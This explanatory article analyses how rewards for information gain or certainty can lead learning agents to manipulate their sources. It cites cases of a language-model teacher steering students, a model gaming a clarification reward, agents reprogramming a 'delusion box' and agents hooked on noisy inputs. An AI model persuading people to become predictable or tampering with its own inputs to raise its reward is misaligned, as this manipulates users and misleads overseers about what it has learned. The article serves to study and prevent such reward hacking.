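# When rewarding information gain gives agents an incentive to manipulate their information sources

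## What it means to reward an agent for learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward usually measures success at a task, such as points in a game. Designers can also reward the agent for learning, that is, for becoming less uncertain about something. Such rewards get agents to explore unfamiliar surroundings and ask useful questions, but some also give agents a reason to interfere with what they are meant to learn about.

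Suppose an assistant orders dinner for one person and earns reward for knowing what she wants. On the first evening, it cannot tell whether she would like noodles, curry or pizza. It can ask her, or it can praise the pizzeria every day for a month, until pizza is all she ever wants and it can predict her wishes almost perfectly. The assistant gains real knowledge either way, but praising the pizzeria works by making her preferences easier to predict.

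Related behaviour has appeared in training. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to teach simulated students, with extra reward when a second model could tell from the conversation which style of lesson the student preferred. In one version, the extra reward depended only on how confident the second model was, not on whether it was right. The teacher trained this way pushed hands-on activities on students who had asked for stories, which Wan and colleagues call "controlling behavior".

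### Beliefs, bits and information gain

Four terms help explain what such a reward measures. The *target* is the quantity the agent is trying to learn, such as the person's taste in food. The *source* is where the evidence comes from, such as the person herself, a stream of data, or an environment. The *channel* is the process that turns the state of the source into something the agent observes, such as a question and its answer. The agent's *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible values of the target.

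Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, and the agent gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. This starting belief is called the prior. The agent tosses the coin once and updates its belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the chance of the observed result if that possibility were true, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. The rescaled probabilities are the agent's new belief, called the posterior. If the coin lands heads, the fair coin gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and the two-headed coin gets 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, which rescale to 1/3 and 2/3. If it lands tails, the coin must be fair.

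*Entropy* measures how spread out a belief is. If p stands for the probability of each possibility in turn, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) defines the information gain of an experiment as the entropy of the prior minus the entropy of the posterior. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed, which is an entropy of 1 bit. If a toss lands tails, the coin must be fair and no uncertainty remains. If it lands heads, the coin is twice as likely to be two-headed as fair, which leaves 0.92 bits. Heads comes up three times in four, so on average 0.69 bits remain and the expected information gain of the toss is 0.31 bits. This quantity is also called the mutual information between the observation and the target. An information-gain reward gives the agent this amount, or an estimate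 of it.

Expected information gain is never negative, but a particular observation can leave the agent less certain than before, as *Optimal experimental design* (2024) points out. If the agent starts out 80% sure that the coin is fair, its entropy is 0.72 bits. Heads lowers that probability to two in three and raises the entropy to 0.92 bits. But tails would prove the coin fair, so the toss still has an expected gain of 0.17 bits.

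When the target is fixed, the total reward for learning about it is limited. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. Under the paper's prior, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about whether and when the alarm will ring. If later rewards count as much as early ones, every policy eventually collects the same 2 bits in expectation. There is no such limit when the target keeps changing. If the target is the face a fair die currently shows, each throw creates new uncertainty and each look removes it, so the agent gains log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, every time. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda, calls this "camping on a toy". An agent can therefore increase its reward by creating new uncertainty to resolve, which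 is the reverse of what the dinner assistant does.

### Where designers use such rewards

The idea of rewarding an agent for learning comes from statistics. In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed that a scientist whose only aim is to learn should compare experiments by how much information they are expected to yield. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* describes this as using information itself as the utility. Machine learning researchers adopted the idea in *active learning*, where a program that can get only a limited number of labels chooses which examples to have labelled. *Bayesian Active Learning for Censored Regression* (2024) treats each candidate example as an experiment and its label as the outcome.

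In reinforcement learning, the main use of rewarding information gain is to encourage exploration. An agent that receives task reward only rarely, say at the exit of a maze, needs some other reason to try unfamiliar corridors. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) rewards the agent for transitions that reveal something about the rules by which the environment responds to actions. Designers either add such a bonus to the task reward or use it alone in a first phase, when the agent only builds a model of its world. In related work, the agent chooses where to look. In *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards* (Satsangi, Lim and colleagues, 2020), a system selected sensors in a shopping mall to work out where a person was.

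More recent work applies information gain to learning what a user wants. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a language model to step in with a question when a vague request causes trouble for an agent doing customer-service tasks. The reward is the increase in the probability the model assigns to the customer's true goal, which the training data supply. Task success rose by 3.7% on average compared with no clarification, with 0.3 extra steps. When the simulated customer revealed its goal in reply to any generic question, the model tended to collect the reward without learning to ask good questions, so Deng and colleagues trained it with a strict customer that answers only specific, relevant questions. *CLAIM* (2026) uses the same kind of measure to choose among candidate questions. It simulates an answer to each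 and keeps the question that most reduces the entropy of the system's possible replies.

How much the agent can affect its target varies a good deal across these uses. Reading one camera instead of another does not move the shopper, and asking for a photograph's label does not change what is in the photograph. In a conversation, though, the agent's questions can change the person's mind.

### Information as a reward and information as a means

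An agent may also seek information without being rewarded for it. Suppose someone offers the agent a bet on the earlier coin, which is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. The bet pays $1 if the coin is two-headed and loses $1 if it is fair, so it is worth nothing on average. If the agent can toss the coin once for free before deciding, heads raises the probability that the coin is two-headed to 2/3 and makes the bet worth 33 cents. After tails, the agent declines. Heads comes up three times in four, so the toss is worth 25 cents. Without the bet, the toss is worth nothing to an agent that cares only about money, but an agent rewarded for information gain still earns its expected 0.31 bits.

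*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) builds a theory of exploration on this distinction. It defines the value of information as the extra return that the best possible learner could expect because of what it has observed so far. Watching television may teach an agent a great deal and still have a value of zero, if nothing on it helps the agent get more reward later. Searching an empty part of a maze has positive value, since it narrows down where the exit can be. The paper's running example is a caterpillar that hatches on a weed and does not know whether the bush next to it offers better food, which it does one time in ten. Going to look uses energy and means missing a meal. Because the information is useful to the caterpillar only for finding food, it should go if it gives enough weight to the future, and otherwise stay and eat. On this view, an information bonus approximates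 a value that ordinary learning algorithms fail to take into account, and it misleads an agent wherever the two differ.

### Why free information cannot hurt, and when it can

A classic theorem, published by I. J. Good in 1967, supports looking before deciding for an agent that treats information as a means. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage's 1954 book on the foundations of statistics. The theorem concerns a single decision maker who updates by Bayes' rule and maximizes expected utility. If making an observation does not itself reduce utility, observing before choosing has at least as high an expected utility as choosing at once. Its expected utility is strictly higher whenever no single act would be best for every possible result.

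In the proof, P(e) is the probability of result e, and U(a | e) is the expected utility of act a given e.

Choosing at once: maxₐ Σₑ P(e) U(a | e)

Looking first: Σₑ P(e) maxₐ U(a | e)

In the first line, the agent must choose one act for all results, while in the second it chooses the best act for each result. Since it could still choose the same act every time, the second line is never lower than the first. This comparison holds only in expectation. On a given day, looking can leave the agent worse off, because a fair coin can land heads and lead it into a losing bet.

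For an observation to count as "free", Ahmed and Salow explain in *Don't Look Now*, it may change the agent's beliefs about the events that decide whether an act succeeds, but it must not change those events. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates a violation with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, and when asked whether he is sure it is dry, he replies that he lit it a little while ago to make sure. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, adds a case in which the observation makes an act less valuable without changing anything else. A reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography is worse off for learning who the murderer is, because the novel was worth reading only for the suspense.

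For Costello the change is a mishap, because he wants a working match and his test has used one up. An agent rewarded for its own certainty would count the same test as a success. The theorem also covers only the decision-maker's utility, so it guarantees nothing for the person being observed. Even an agent that wants information only as a means may find it useful to change that person. This possibility comes up again in assistance games, in which a human and an assistant share a goal that only the human knows.

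### Three places to tamper

If we put a coin under a cup and reward an agent for knowing which side is up, the agent can lift the cup and look. It can also tamper with the source by reaching underneath and laying the coin heads up, which removes the same 1 bit of uncertainty.

Acting on the channel changes how the state of the source reaches the agent. This is often harmless, as when the agent switches on a lamp or asks a question more clearly. A leading question can be harmful. If the user would say yes whatever she wanted, her answer carries no information, and an agent that takes it at face value becomes confident without good reason. A decision maker who understood the channel would gain nothing from asking such a question. The statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that no Bayesian decision maker does better with a noisier version of an experiment than with the original,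 a result set out in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An agent therefore benefits from degrading the channel only when its reward depends on something other than good decisions.

That leaves the estimator, the program that turns observations into a belief, and its inputs. Good's theorem assumes that the agent will update correctly. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who won't, because his captor is about to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes. A learning agent's updates can go wrong without such interference if its reward comes from an estimator that it can influence. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) guards against one form of this by scoring clarifying questions with a frozen model, so that the scoring does not drift as the agent trains. Freezing the estimator does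 not protect its inputs. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the model that read the lessons was also frozen, and the researchers had instructed each simulated student to keep to one learning style, but the teacher could still write a conversation that looked like a lesson with a hands-on student.

In the broad sense, *source manipulation* means changing the source, the channel or the agent's own inputs because doing so raises the agent's measured knowledge. Checking the agent's belief against the true answer exposes a misled estimator and usually a leading question, but not a coin the agent has laid heads up, because the agent's belief about that coin is correct. Statisticians who design experiments seldom need to worry about this, since the prior over the target is, in the words of Rainforth and colleagues, "usually assumed to be independent of our chosen design". An agent that can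 turn over the coin under the cup breaks that assumption, and whether it gains reward by turning the coin depends on the exact reward formula.

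## How the choice of formula creates or removes the incentive

A *certainty reward* depends on how little uncertainty about the target remains at some later time, however that came about. An information-gain reward depends on how much uncertainty the agent can expect its observations to remove. In the example of the coin under the cup, both rewards give the agent a reason to lift the cup and look. Laying the coin heads up without looking earns as much as looking does under the certainty reward, but earns nothing under the information-gain reward.

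### Learning and control

Let a be the agent's action, O what it then observes, and X the state of the target when the reward falls due. H(X | a) is the uncertainty about the target once the agent has acted but before it has observed anything. The mutual information between target and observation is the average drop from that level, where E stands for the average over possible observations:

I(X; O | a) = H(X | a) − E[H(X | O, a)]

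Moving the terms around gives

−E[H(X | O, a)] = I(X; O | a) − H(X | a)

The left side is the certainty reward. On the right, I(X; O | a) is how much the agent learns about the target, and H(X | a) is how variable the target is given the agent's action. An agent can raise the reward by learning more or by controlling the target so that it varies less. This split follows from the definition of mutual information and isn't taken from a particular paper.

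If the target was settled before the agent acted, H(X | a) is the same for every action. The two rewards then differ only by a constant, and the agent can raise either one only by changing the channel. If the agent can change the target, it can also raise the certainty reward by reducing H(X | a). For example, laying the coin heads up reduces H(X | a) from 1 bit to 0. The information gain is then 0 because nothing remains to be learned, but the certainty reward rises by 1 bit.

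Researchers often treat information gain and negative entropy as the same reward, but the two are not equivalent when actions alter H(X | a). Satsangi and colleagues, for example, introduce their reward as an expected drop in entropy and then work with negative entropy. This does no harm in their shopping mall setting, where the agent only chooses sensors. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) first describes minimizing the entropy of an agent's belief as equivalent to maximizing information gain, but later defines separate rewards for the two, because an agent may set off chaotic events that it only partly understands, and so gain information while becoming less certain.

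Rewarding "information gain" as a "reduction in uncertainty" can create different incentives, depending on when the starting uncertainty is measured. If the program subtracts the final entropy from the entropy *before* the agent acted, the agent's action can't change the starting figure, so the result is equivalent to a certainty reward. Laying the coin heads up would earn the full bit. To reward only learning, the program must start from the entropy after the action has had its effect and before the observation arrives. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues, 2016) defines information gain this way for robots that gather data.

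Replacing entropy with another measure of uncertainty does not help. Lauri and colleagues' definition allows any non-negative, concave measure, including the probability of guessing wrong, and the same rearrangement works for all of them.

The closest published parallel is *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), which studies models whose predictions influence what they predict. It divides a new model's error into the error on existing data and the change in error caused by the model shifting the data. It calls reducing the first part learning and exploiting the shift steering. Suppose half of a delivery service's users order noodles, half order curry, and the service predicts noodles for everyone. It is wrong half the time. If the service acts on its prediction by moving noodles to the top of the menu, and 95% of users then order them, the error falls to 5% although the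 service has learned nothing about anyone. *Performative Power* (2022) points out that a firm that accounts for its own influence can predict at least as well as one that does not, since it can steer people "towards more predictable behavior". Both papers measure error against what people actually do, so the steering they describe does not depend on misplaced confidence.

### Asking, testing and persuading

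The two rewards can differ widely. In an invented example, an assistant is rewarded for knowing whether a person will prefer noodles or curry next week. It starts at even odds, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and has three options.

It can ask her. She is busy and does not think about it much, so her answer matches her preference only 80% of the time. The answer leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 0.28 bits.

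The assistant can stage a test by pretending that the kitchen is about to close and that she must choose a dish at once. Her choice reveals her preference 99% of the time, which leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 0.92 bits.

The assistant can instead persuade her by praising noodles every day. If she already preferred noodles, she still does, and if she preferred curry, there is a nine in ten chance that she switches. The probability that she now prefers noodles is 95%, so uncertainty about her later preference has fallen by 0.71 bits, to 0.29 bits. But the assistant has observed nothing and knows no more about what she originally liked.

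The assistant can also combine persuasion with a question or a test. All figures below are in bits.

| What the assistant does | Uncertainty left about her later preference | Information gained about her later preference | Information gained about her original preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Stage a test | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Persuade | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuade, then ask | 0.23 | 0.06 | less than 0.01 |
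| Persuade, then test | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Of the three single actions, a certainty reward ranks the test first, persuasion second and the question last. An information-gain reward also ranks the test first, but ranks the question above persuasion. So if no test is available, the assistant will persuade her under the certainty reward but ask her under the information-gain reward.

When the assistant can combine actions, the certainty reward favours persuading her and then testing her, because this leaves less uncertainty than the test alone. The extra reward is only 0.04 bits, so a small penalty for persuasion would cancel it. Without the test, persuading her before asking leaves 0.23 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.72 for asking alone, and a small penalty would not be enough to cancel the advantage. The information-gain reward is higher without persuasion in both cases, because persuasion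 leaves less uncertainty for an observation to remove.

Persuasion also destroys evidence about her earlier preference. Before the campaign, a perfect reading of her preference would have provided one full bit. Afterward, a perfect reading of her new preference provides only 0.05 bits about the old one, because nearly everyone now prefers noodles whatever they liked before. If the designer defines the target as her preference *before* the assistant acted, H(X | a) becomes a constant and persuasion loses its value under either reward, but the staged test does not.

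Rewarding the assistant for correct guesses, checked against her later choices, would not change the ranking. An assistant that guesses the likelier dish is right 80% of the time after asking, 95% after persuading and 99% after the test. Satsangi and colleagues prove a general version of this link. They compare negative entropy with a *grounded reward*, which the agent earns when its guess about the target matches a true label. If a correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then after a constant shift the expected reward falls short of negative entropy by at most log(e + n − 1) − 1, where n is the number of possible values and the logarithm is natural. For two dishes that is about 0.31, or 0.45 bits. They welcome the result because such a reward is much easier to compute than entropy. But a reward that closely tracks certainty also tracks its control term, so using it for a target the agent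 can change gives the agent an incentive to change that target.

The staged test ranks first under both rewards because neither formula contains anything about the person except the state of the target. A faked closing time and a free tasting plate score the same if they reveal her preference equally well. Roboticists have built agents that look for such tests. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), a person's actions depend on the robot's, so the robot can choose actions that prompt informative responses about the person's "internal reward parameters", the numbers that represent what the person cares about. It weighs this information gain against the reward it expects under its current estimate. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses a similar method as a baseline for its own. In both papers,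 the robot acts on the person to learn more about their goal, and it gains nothing by changing that goal. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues make the same distinction for agents in general, between interventions that obtain information and interventions that directly control an outcome.

In practice, learning about a source and manipulating it can support each other. Touchette and Lloyd proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that each bit a device gathers about a physical system lets it lower the system's entropy by at most one bit more than it could without looking. An agent that can pick up a coin and lay it heads up needs no information. If it can only turn the coin over, doing so blindly leaves the odds even. If it looks first, it can turn the coin over only when tails is showing, and anyone who knows it does this can be sure of heads. One bit of information has then removed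 one bit of entropy, the most allowed by the theorem, which is set out in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. An assistant rewarded for certainty may likewise benefit from asking an honest question if the answer tells it whom to persuade.

### Unsettling a preference before asking about it

The information-gain reward works as intended when the agent cannot change the target, but it has the opposite fault when the agent can.

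Suppose the assistant already thinks it 90% likely that the person prefers noodles. Its uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so it can gain at most 0.47 bits by asking her. If it first tells her enough good things about curry to make the odds even, it can gain up to 1 bit. The assistant then earns about twice as much reward from a perfectly reliable answer, although it ends up certain either way.

The result is worse when her answers are right only 80% of the time. If the assistant asks her straight away, it gains 0.10 bits and is left with 0.36 bits of uncertainty. If it unsettles her first, it gains 0.28 bits and is left with 0.72. It gets nearly three times the reward and ends up with twice the uncertainty. Rewarding certainty would have discouraged this, and so would rewarding information gain about her original preference. Even a perfect answer after the unsettling carries only about 0.11 bits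 about what she used to like, compared with 0.47 before. These figures, like those for persuasion, come from worked examples, not experiments.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that throws a die again and again. This works in the same way, except that throwing a die harms nobody. The paper proposes making energy scarce so that the agent cannot keep playing with one toy. Unsettling the target would then use up scarce energy, but the formula would stay the same. The paper presents this as a plan for experiments and reports no results for it.

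Lauri and colleagues found a mild form of the problem in robot navigation. A robot that is unsure of its position can move fast or slowly. Moving fast makes its position harder to predict, and after either move a sensor supplies the same amount of information. Suppose the robot starts with 3 bits of uncertainty, a fast move adds 2 bits, a slow one adds half a bit, and the sensor removes 1. The robot ends with 4 bits after a fast move and 2.5 after a slow one. Lauri and colleagues write that information gain favors the fast move, but under their own definition both moves gain exactly 1 bit and so earn the same reward. Equal rewards are still a defect, because the robot ought to avoid getting lost. If the sensor removes more uncertainty when there is more to remove, the fast move earns the higher reward.

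The proposed solution is to reward low entropy instead, which is called a certainty reward. This makes sense when the target is the robot's own position, since a robot that moves predictably is doing its job well, but when the target is a person's taste in food, the same term rewards keeping that person predictable. Whether control is good or bad depends on what is being controlled, and the formula doesn't account for that.

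A formula can also score how informative a situation is without reference to the agent's current uncertainty. The robots in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals* look for situations in which people with different goals would act differently, and each situation has a fixed score. The paper contrasts this with information gain, which can lead a robot to spend too long on states it is uncertain about, even when they are unlikely to reveal the person's goal. With a fixed score, the dinner assistant's question would score the same at 90/10 as at even odds, so the assistant would earn nothing by unsettling the person beforehand. It would still have an incentive to stage tests, because different goals show most clearly in them.

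### Adding up rewards over many steps

Most agents receive reward at every step, and small differences in how the steps add up can open or close a loophole. Write H₀ for the agent's entropy at the start, H₁ for its entropy after one step, and so on up to H_T. If each step's reward is the drop in entropy, everything in the middle cancels:

(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_T₋₁ − H_T) = H₀ − H_T

Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) prove this property for a language model that learns to search for documents before answering a question. They estimate the model's belief by sampling several answers and grouping those that mean the same thing. The target is the correct answer, which no search can change.

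A misleading document can make the model's answers more varied and so produce a negative reward. Hu and colleagues regard this as useful because it discourages searches that confuse the model. Suppose a designer thinks it unfair to punish an agent for exploring, and so counts only the drops in entropy. If the agent's entropy goes from 1 bit to 0.47, back up to 1, and down to 0.47 again, counting both rises and drops gives a total of 0.53 bits, the same as if the agent had stopped after the first drop. Counting only the drops gives 1.06 bits, and each further round adds another 0.53. An agent whose beliefs depend heavily on what it read last could earn this extra reward by alternating between an unreliable document and a good one, and an assistant could earn it by confusing its user and then asking her what she wants.

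The same thing happens with rewards for physical progress. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts a 1998 example from Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent can learn to run in circles, collecting reward for "making progress" without ever reaching its goal. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) proves that, for an agent navigating a grid, the total reward from a naive progress bonus grows in proportion to the number of laps. The standard fix, potential-based shaping, subtracts as much reward for moving back as it adds for moving forward, apart from a small correction for discounting.

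Telescoping closes the loophole for cycles but leaves the one for persuasion open. The sum H₀ − H_T depends on how uncertain the agent is at the end, and if the target can change, persuading someone lowers that figure as surely as asking does. Discounting makes this plainer still. Most reinforcement learning agents multiply the reward of each later step by another factor of γ, a number slightly below 1. If such an agent runs indefinitely and earns the drop in entropy at each step, its total is

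H₀ − (1 − γ)(H₁ + γH₂ + γ²H₃ + …)

The weights on the later entropies add up to 1, so the agent minimizes a weighted average of its uncertainty over all future moments. A formula meant to reward each new discovery therefore in effect rewards certainty at every future moment.

Mutual information adds up differently. Each step's gain starts from the entropy after the target has changed, so no step is charged for uncertainty that the change itself created. Over a whole run, with no discounting, the expected total is

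total information gain = (H₀ − H_T) + uncertainty added by changes in the target

Changes that make the target more predictable count as negative added uncertainty. In the example with reliable answers, the person's preference started with 0.47 bits of uncertainty and ended with none, while the campaign for curry added 0.53 bits. The assistant therefore earned 0.47 + 0.53 = 1 bit. A fixed target has no added uncertainty, so the total has a ceiling. With a changeable target, the agent earns the most by making it change often in ways the agent can then observe.

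Hu and colleagues do not train directly on the entropy drop, for another reason. A model can become very confident of a wrong answer, and the entropy formula would reward that. They instead reward the model for raising the log-probability of the known correct answer and for getting the final answer right, and they report average improvements of up to 5.4% over other search-based methods. They score each search against a version of the question without any retrieved facts, not against the previous step, so the telescoping proof does not automatically apply to their reward.

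### Pressure on people to be predictable

In the examples so far, the agent was rewarded for certainty about a person's preference. Rewarding certainty about something else can also put pressure on people, if their actions affect it. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, makes this observation about a hypothetical highly capable agent that runs a car factory. The agent's designers can add a penalty that applies when the expected spread in the number of cars produced is too large. Holtman sees two benefits: the penalty gives the agent a reason to gather more information, and it leads the agent to avoid gambles that raise average output but make actual output erratic.

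The same penalty gives the agent a reason to pressure the people around it to become more predictable. Workers who might change jobs and customers who might change their minds add to the spread in output. The agent can reduce that spread by finding out what they plan to do, or by narrowing what they are able or willing to do. This is the control term again, with a standard deviation in place of an entropy. The designer also can't fix the target, future output, in advance, because the agent's purpose is to produce cars.

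Holtman does not treat such pressure as wrong in itself. Holtman notes that road safety engineering uses both overt and subtle signals to make drivers easier to predict, and few people object to lane markings. The danger is that an agent might apply so much pressure that it violates human freedom or dignity. People could then change the penalty through an input terminal that the design provides for updating the agent's goals. The design also compensates the agent for any reward it would lose through an update, so the agent should not pressure people over how they use the terminal. This remedy depends on somebody noticing the pressure, which is harder when the signals are subtle. Holtman's argument about people is informal reasoning about incentives, and neither the paper's proofs nor its simulations test it.

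Traffic researchers now deliberately pursue the same effect. In *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) designed a planner for self-driving cars that must merge or cross a junction among human drivers. It estimates each driver's intention, such as to yield or to merge aggressively, and limits the risk of the worst outcomes. The paper's premise is that when ambiguity is dangerous, safety requires "not only estimating human behavior but also shaping it". In simulated lane merges and junctions without signals, the planner succeeded more often and finished sooner than existing methods. Making a driver's intention clear a few seconds early is easy to defend because the driver benefits too.

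The planner's objective includes negative expected entropy, which Chakravarty and colleagues call the "expected reduction in uncertainty". (As printed, the planner minimizes this quantity, which would make it seek uncertainty, but the text describes a car that tries to reduce uncertainty.) The earlier identity shows that such a term can reward control as well as learning. Whether this planner could exploit that depends on its model of other drivers. Its belief update treats each driver's intention as something to discover and has no step in which the intention changes in response to the car. Within that model H(X | a) is fixed, so the entropy term can favour only actions that reveal more, and the steering comes from a separate term in the objective. An agent that learns by trial and error needs no model of other drivers. If pushing into a gap tends to make them give way, and the agent's uncertainty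 then falls, training will reinforce the pushing whether or not anyone intended it.

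## Agents that choose or falsify their own inputs

An agent that learns about the world through a camera may be able to tamper with the camera. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would do so. They compared four idealized agents that differ mainly in what they try to maximize, and argued that only the one seeking knowledge would keep observing the real world.

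### The delusion box

All four agents are versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. It treats the world as a computer program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations. The agent doesn't know which program it faces, so it starts with a prior over all of them, and AIXI's own prior gives shorter programs more weight. After each observation, the agent discards every program that would have produced something different. It then uses the remaining programs to predict the results of each course of action and takes the action with the highest expected utility. No real computer could do this, but Ring and Orseau use such agents because only they are guaranteed to find the best strategy.

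The delusion box sits between the world and the agent's sensors. With each action, the agent also sends the box a small program, which the box applies to the incoming observation. At first the box passes observations through unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it to show anything, regardless of what is happening in the world.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it programs the box to show the highest possible reward forever. Ring and Orseau calculate that an agent that earns 0.5 out of a possible 1 without the box will do this once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

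The prediction-seeking agent earns a reward of 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation, and 0 otherwise. It too will use the box, because it can learn that it has one with fewer mistakes than it needs to learn its whole world. Each wrong prediction rules out roughly half or more of the programs the agent still considers possible, measured by their prior weight. In a world whose program has prior weight p, the agent therefore makes about log₂(1/p) mistakes before it can predict everything. Suppose the agent's own world has weight 1/1,024, and all the worlds that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of 1/8. The agent would need about ten mistakes to learn its own world, but only about three to become confident that it has a box. It can then program the box to show only zeros and never make another mistake.

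The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many programs as possible by some distant date. Its utility is the negative of the total prior weight of the programs that still fit its history. With the same numbers, a row of zeros from the box can at best rule out the worlds that have no box, which leaves a weight of 1/8 however long the agent watches. Observing the real world can bring the weight down to 1/1,024, so the agent does better by leaving the box alone.

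Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems with full proofs. Their statement about the knowledge-seeker applies to a version that already knows how its world will respond, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They also claim only that the knowledge-seeker will not use the box *consistently*. Since only its knowledge at the future date counts, their argument doesn't rule out occasional use that leaves it knowing no less by then.

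The knowledge-seeker resists the box because it is trying to learn about the program that runs the whole world, box included, and no action can change that program. If it lays a coin heads up, it learns nothing new about the program, so it gains nothing by making the world simpler. The prediction-seeker's score, however, depends on its next observation, which it can change. It may not even need a box, since it could keep its surroundings still, a possibility known as the dark-room problem.

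### Novelty rewards and the noisy television

Ring and Orseau assume that the world is deterministic. Anything the agent fails to predict is then something it has yet to learn, so it can seek knowledge by seeking surprises. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposes such an agent, which needs no teacher or outside reward, and proves that under suitable conditions it comes to explore its world optimally.

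Chance breaks the link between surprise and knowledge. Let O be the next observation and M the true model of the world. Then

H(O) = I(O; M) + H(O | M)

The left side measures how unpredictable the next observation is. An agent whose novelty reward is −log₂ of the probability it gave to each observation receives this amount on average. The first term on the right is how much the agent can expect to learn about the world. The second is the randomness that would remain even if it knew the true model, which is zero in a deterministic world.

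If a badly tuned television shows one of 1,024 equally likely patterns at each moment, an agent rewarded for novelty earns 10 bits every time it looks, indefinitely. Seeing which way a corridor turns, when left and right are equally likely, earns it 1 bit, once. Aslanides (2017), in *AIXIjs*, tested the effect of such noise on small simulated agents in a 10-by-10 grid. Two agents that sought improbable observations got "hooked on noise" and stopped exploring, while one that sought information gain explored normally.

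In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues found a similar weakness in neural networks. They rewarded agents for errors in predicting the results of their own actions in 54 simulated environments, mostly Atari games. This method often worked well. One version outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games without receiving the game's points as a reward. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the agent learned to stay alive because losing would return it to a screen it could already predict.

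Burda and colleagues then used a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents that also had the novelty reward usually learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

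The agent's ability to change the channel matters because one of the two methods tested in the maze measures prediction error only on features that help reveal which action the agent took. This should screen out a television that flickers on its own, but not one that the agent controls. As Burda and colleagues put it, an agent that is itself the source of randomness "can reward itself without making any actual progress". Like the prediction-seeker, this agent earns reward by interfering with its inputs, though it makes them harder to predict rather than easier. A process that isn't random will also keep producing prediction errors, and therefore reward, if the agent's network is too simple to model it.

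### Paying only for what can be learned

Researchers call uncertainty *epistemic* if more data would reduce it and *aleatoric* otherwise. The repairs to novelty rewards are meant to reward agents only for the epistemic kind.

In theory, an agent rewarded for information gain ignores noise. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) designed a knowledge-seeking agent for worlds that include chance. It gains utility when it becomes less uncertain about which model of the world is true. Once it knows that a television shows random patterns, it learns nothing about the world's rules from another pattern and gains no utility. They show that the agent doesn't treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps, and learns to predict the results even of actions it never takes. But in its most general form the agent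 has to consider every computable world, so practical systems need an approximation.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, train a network to predict both the next observation and how much noise to expect in it. The reward is then

squared prediction error − η × predicted noise

where η sets how heavily the noise counts. They tested this in grid worlds with a noisy television that the agent could operate. An agent rewarded for prediction error alone got stuck, while the corrected agent explored widely. The correction takes time to work, however, because the network must first learn which observations are noisy.

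In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) instead reward improvement in prediction, an idea from the early 1990s. Their agent's reward is the error it would have expected before its model's latest update, minus its error afterward, with both errors on a logarithmic scale. Static is as hard to predict after an update as before, so it yields almost no reward. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that this reward is zero only when the information gain is zero, and is never smaller than a fixed multiple of the gain.

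In one test, a model saw pairs of handwritten digits where the second digit was either a copy of the first or random. The improvement reward fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method took about 400 steps, and until then it rewarded the random pairs more.

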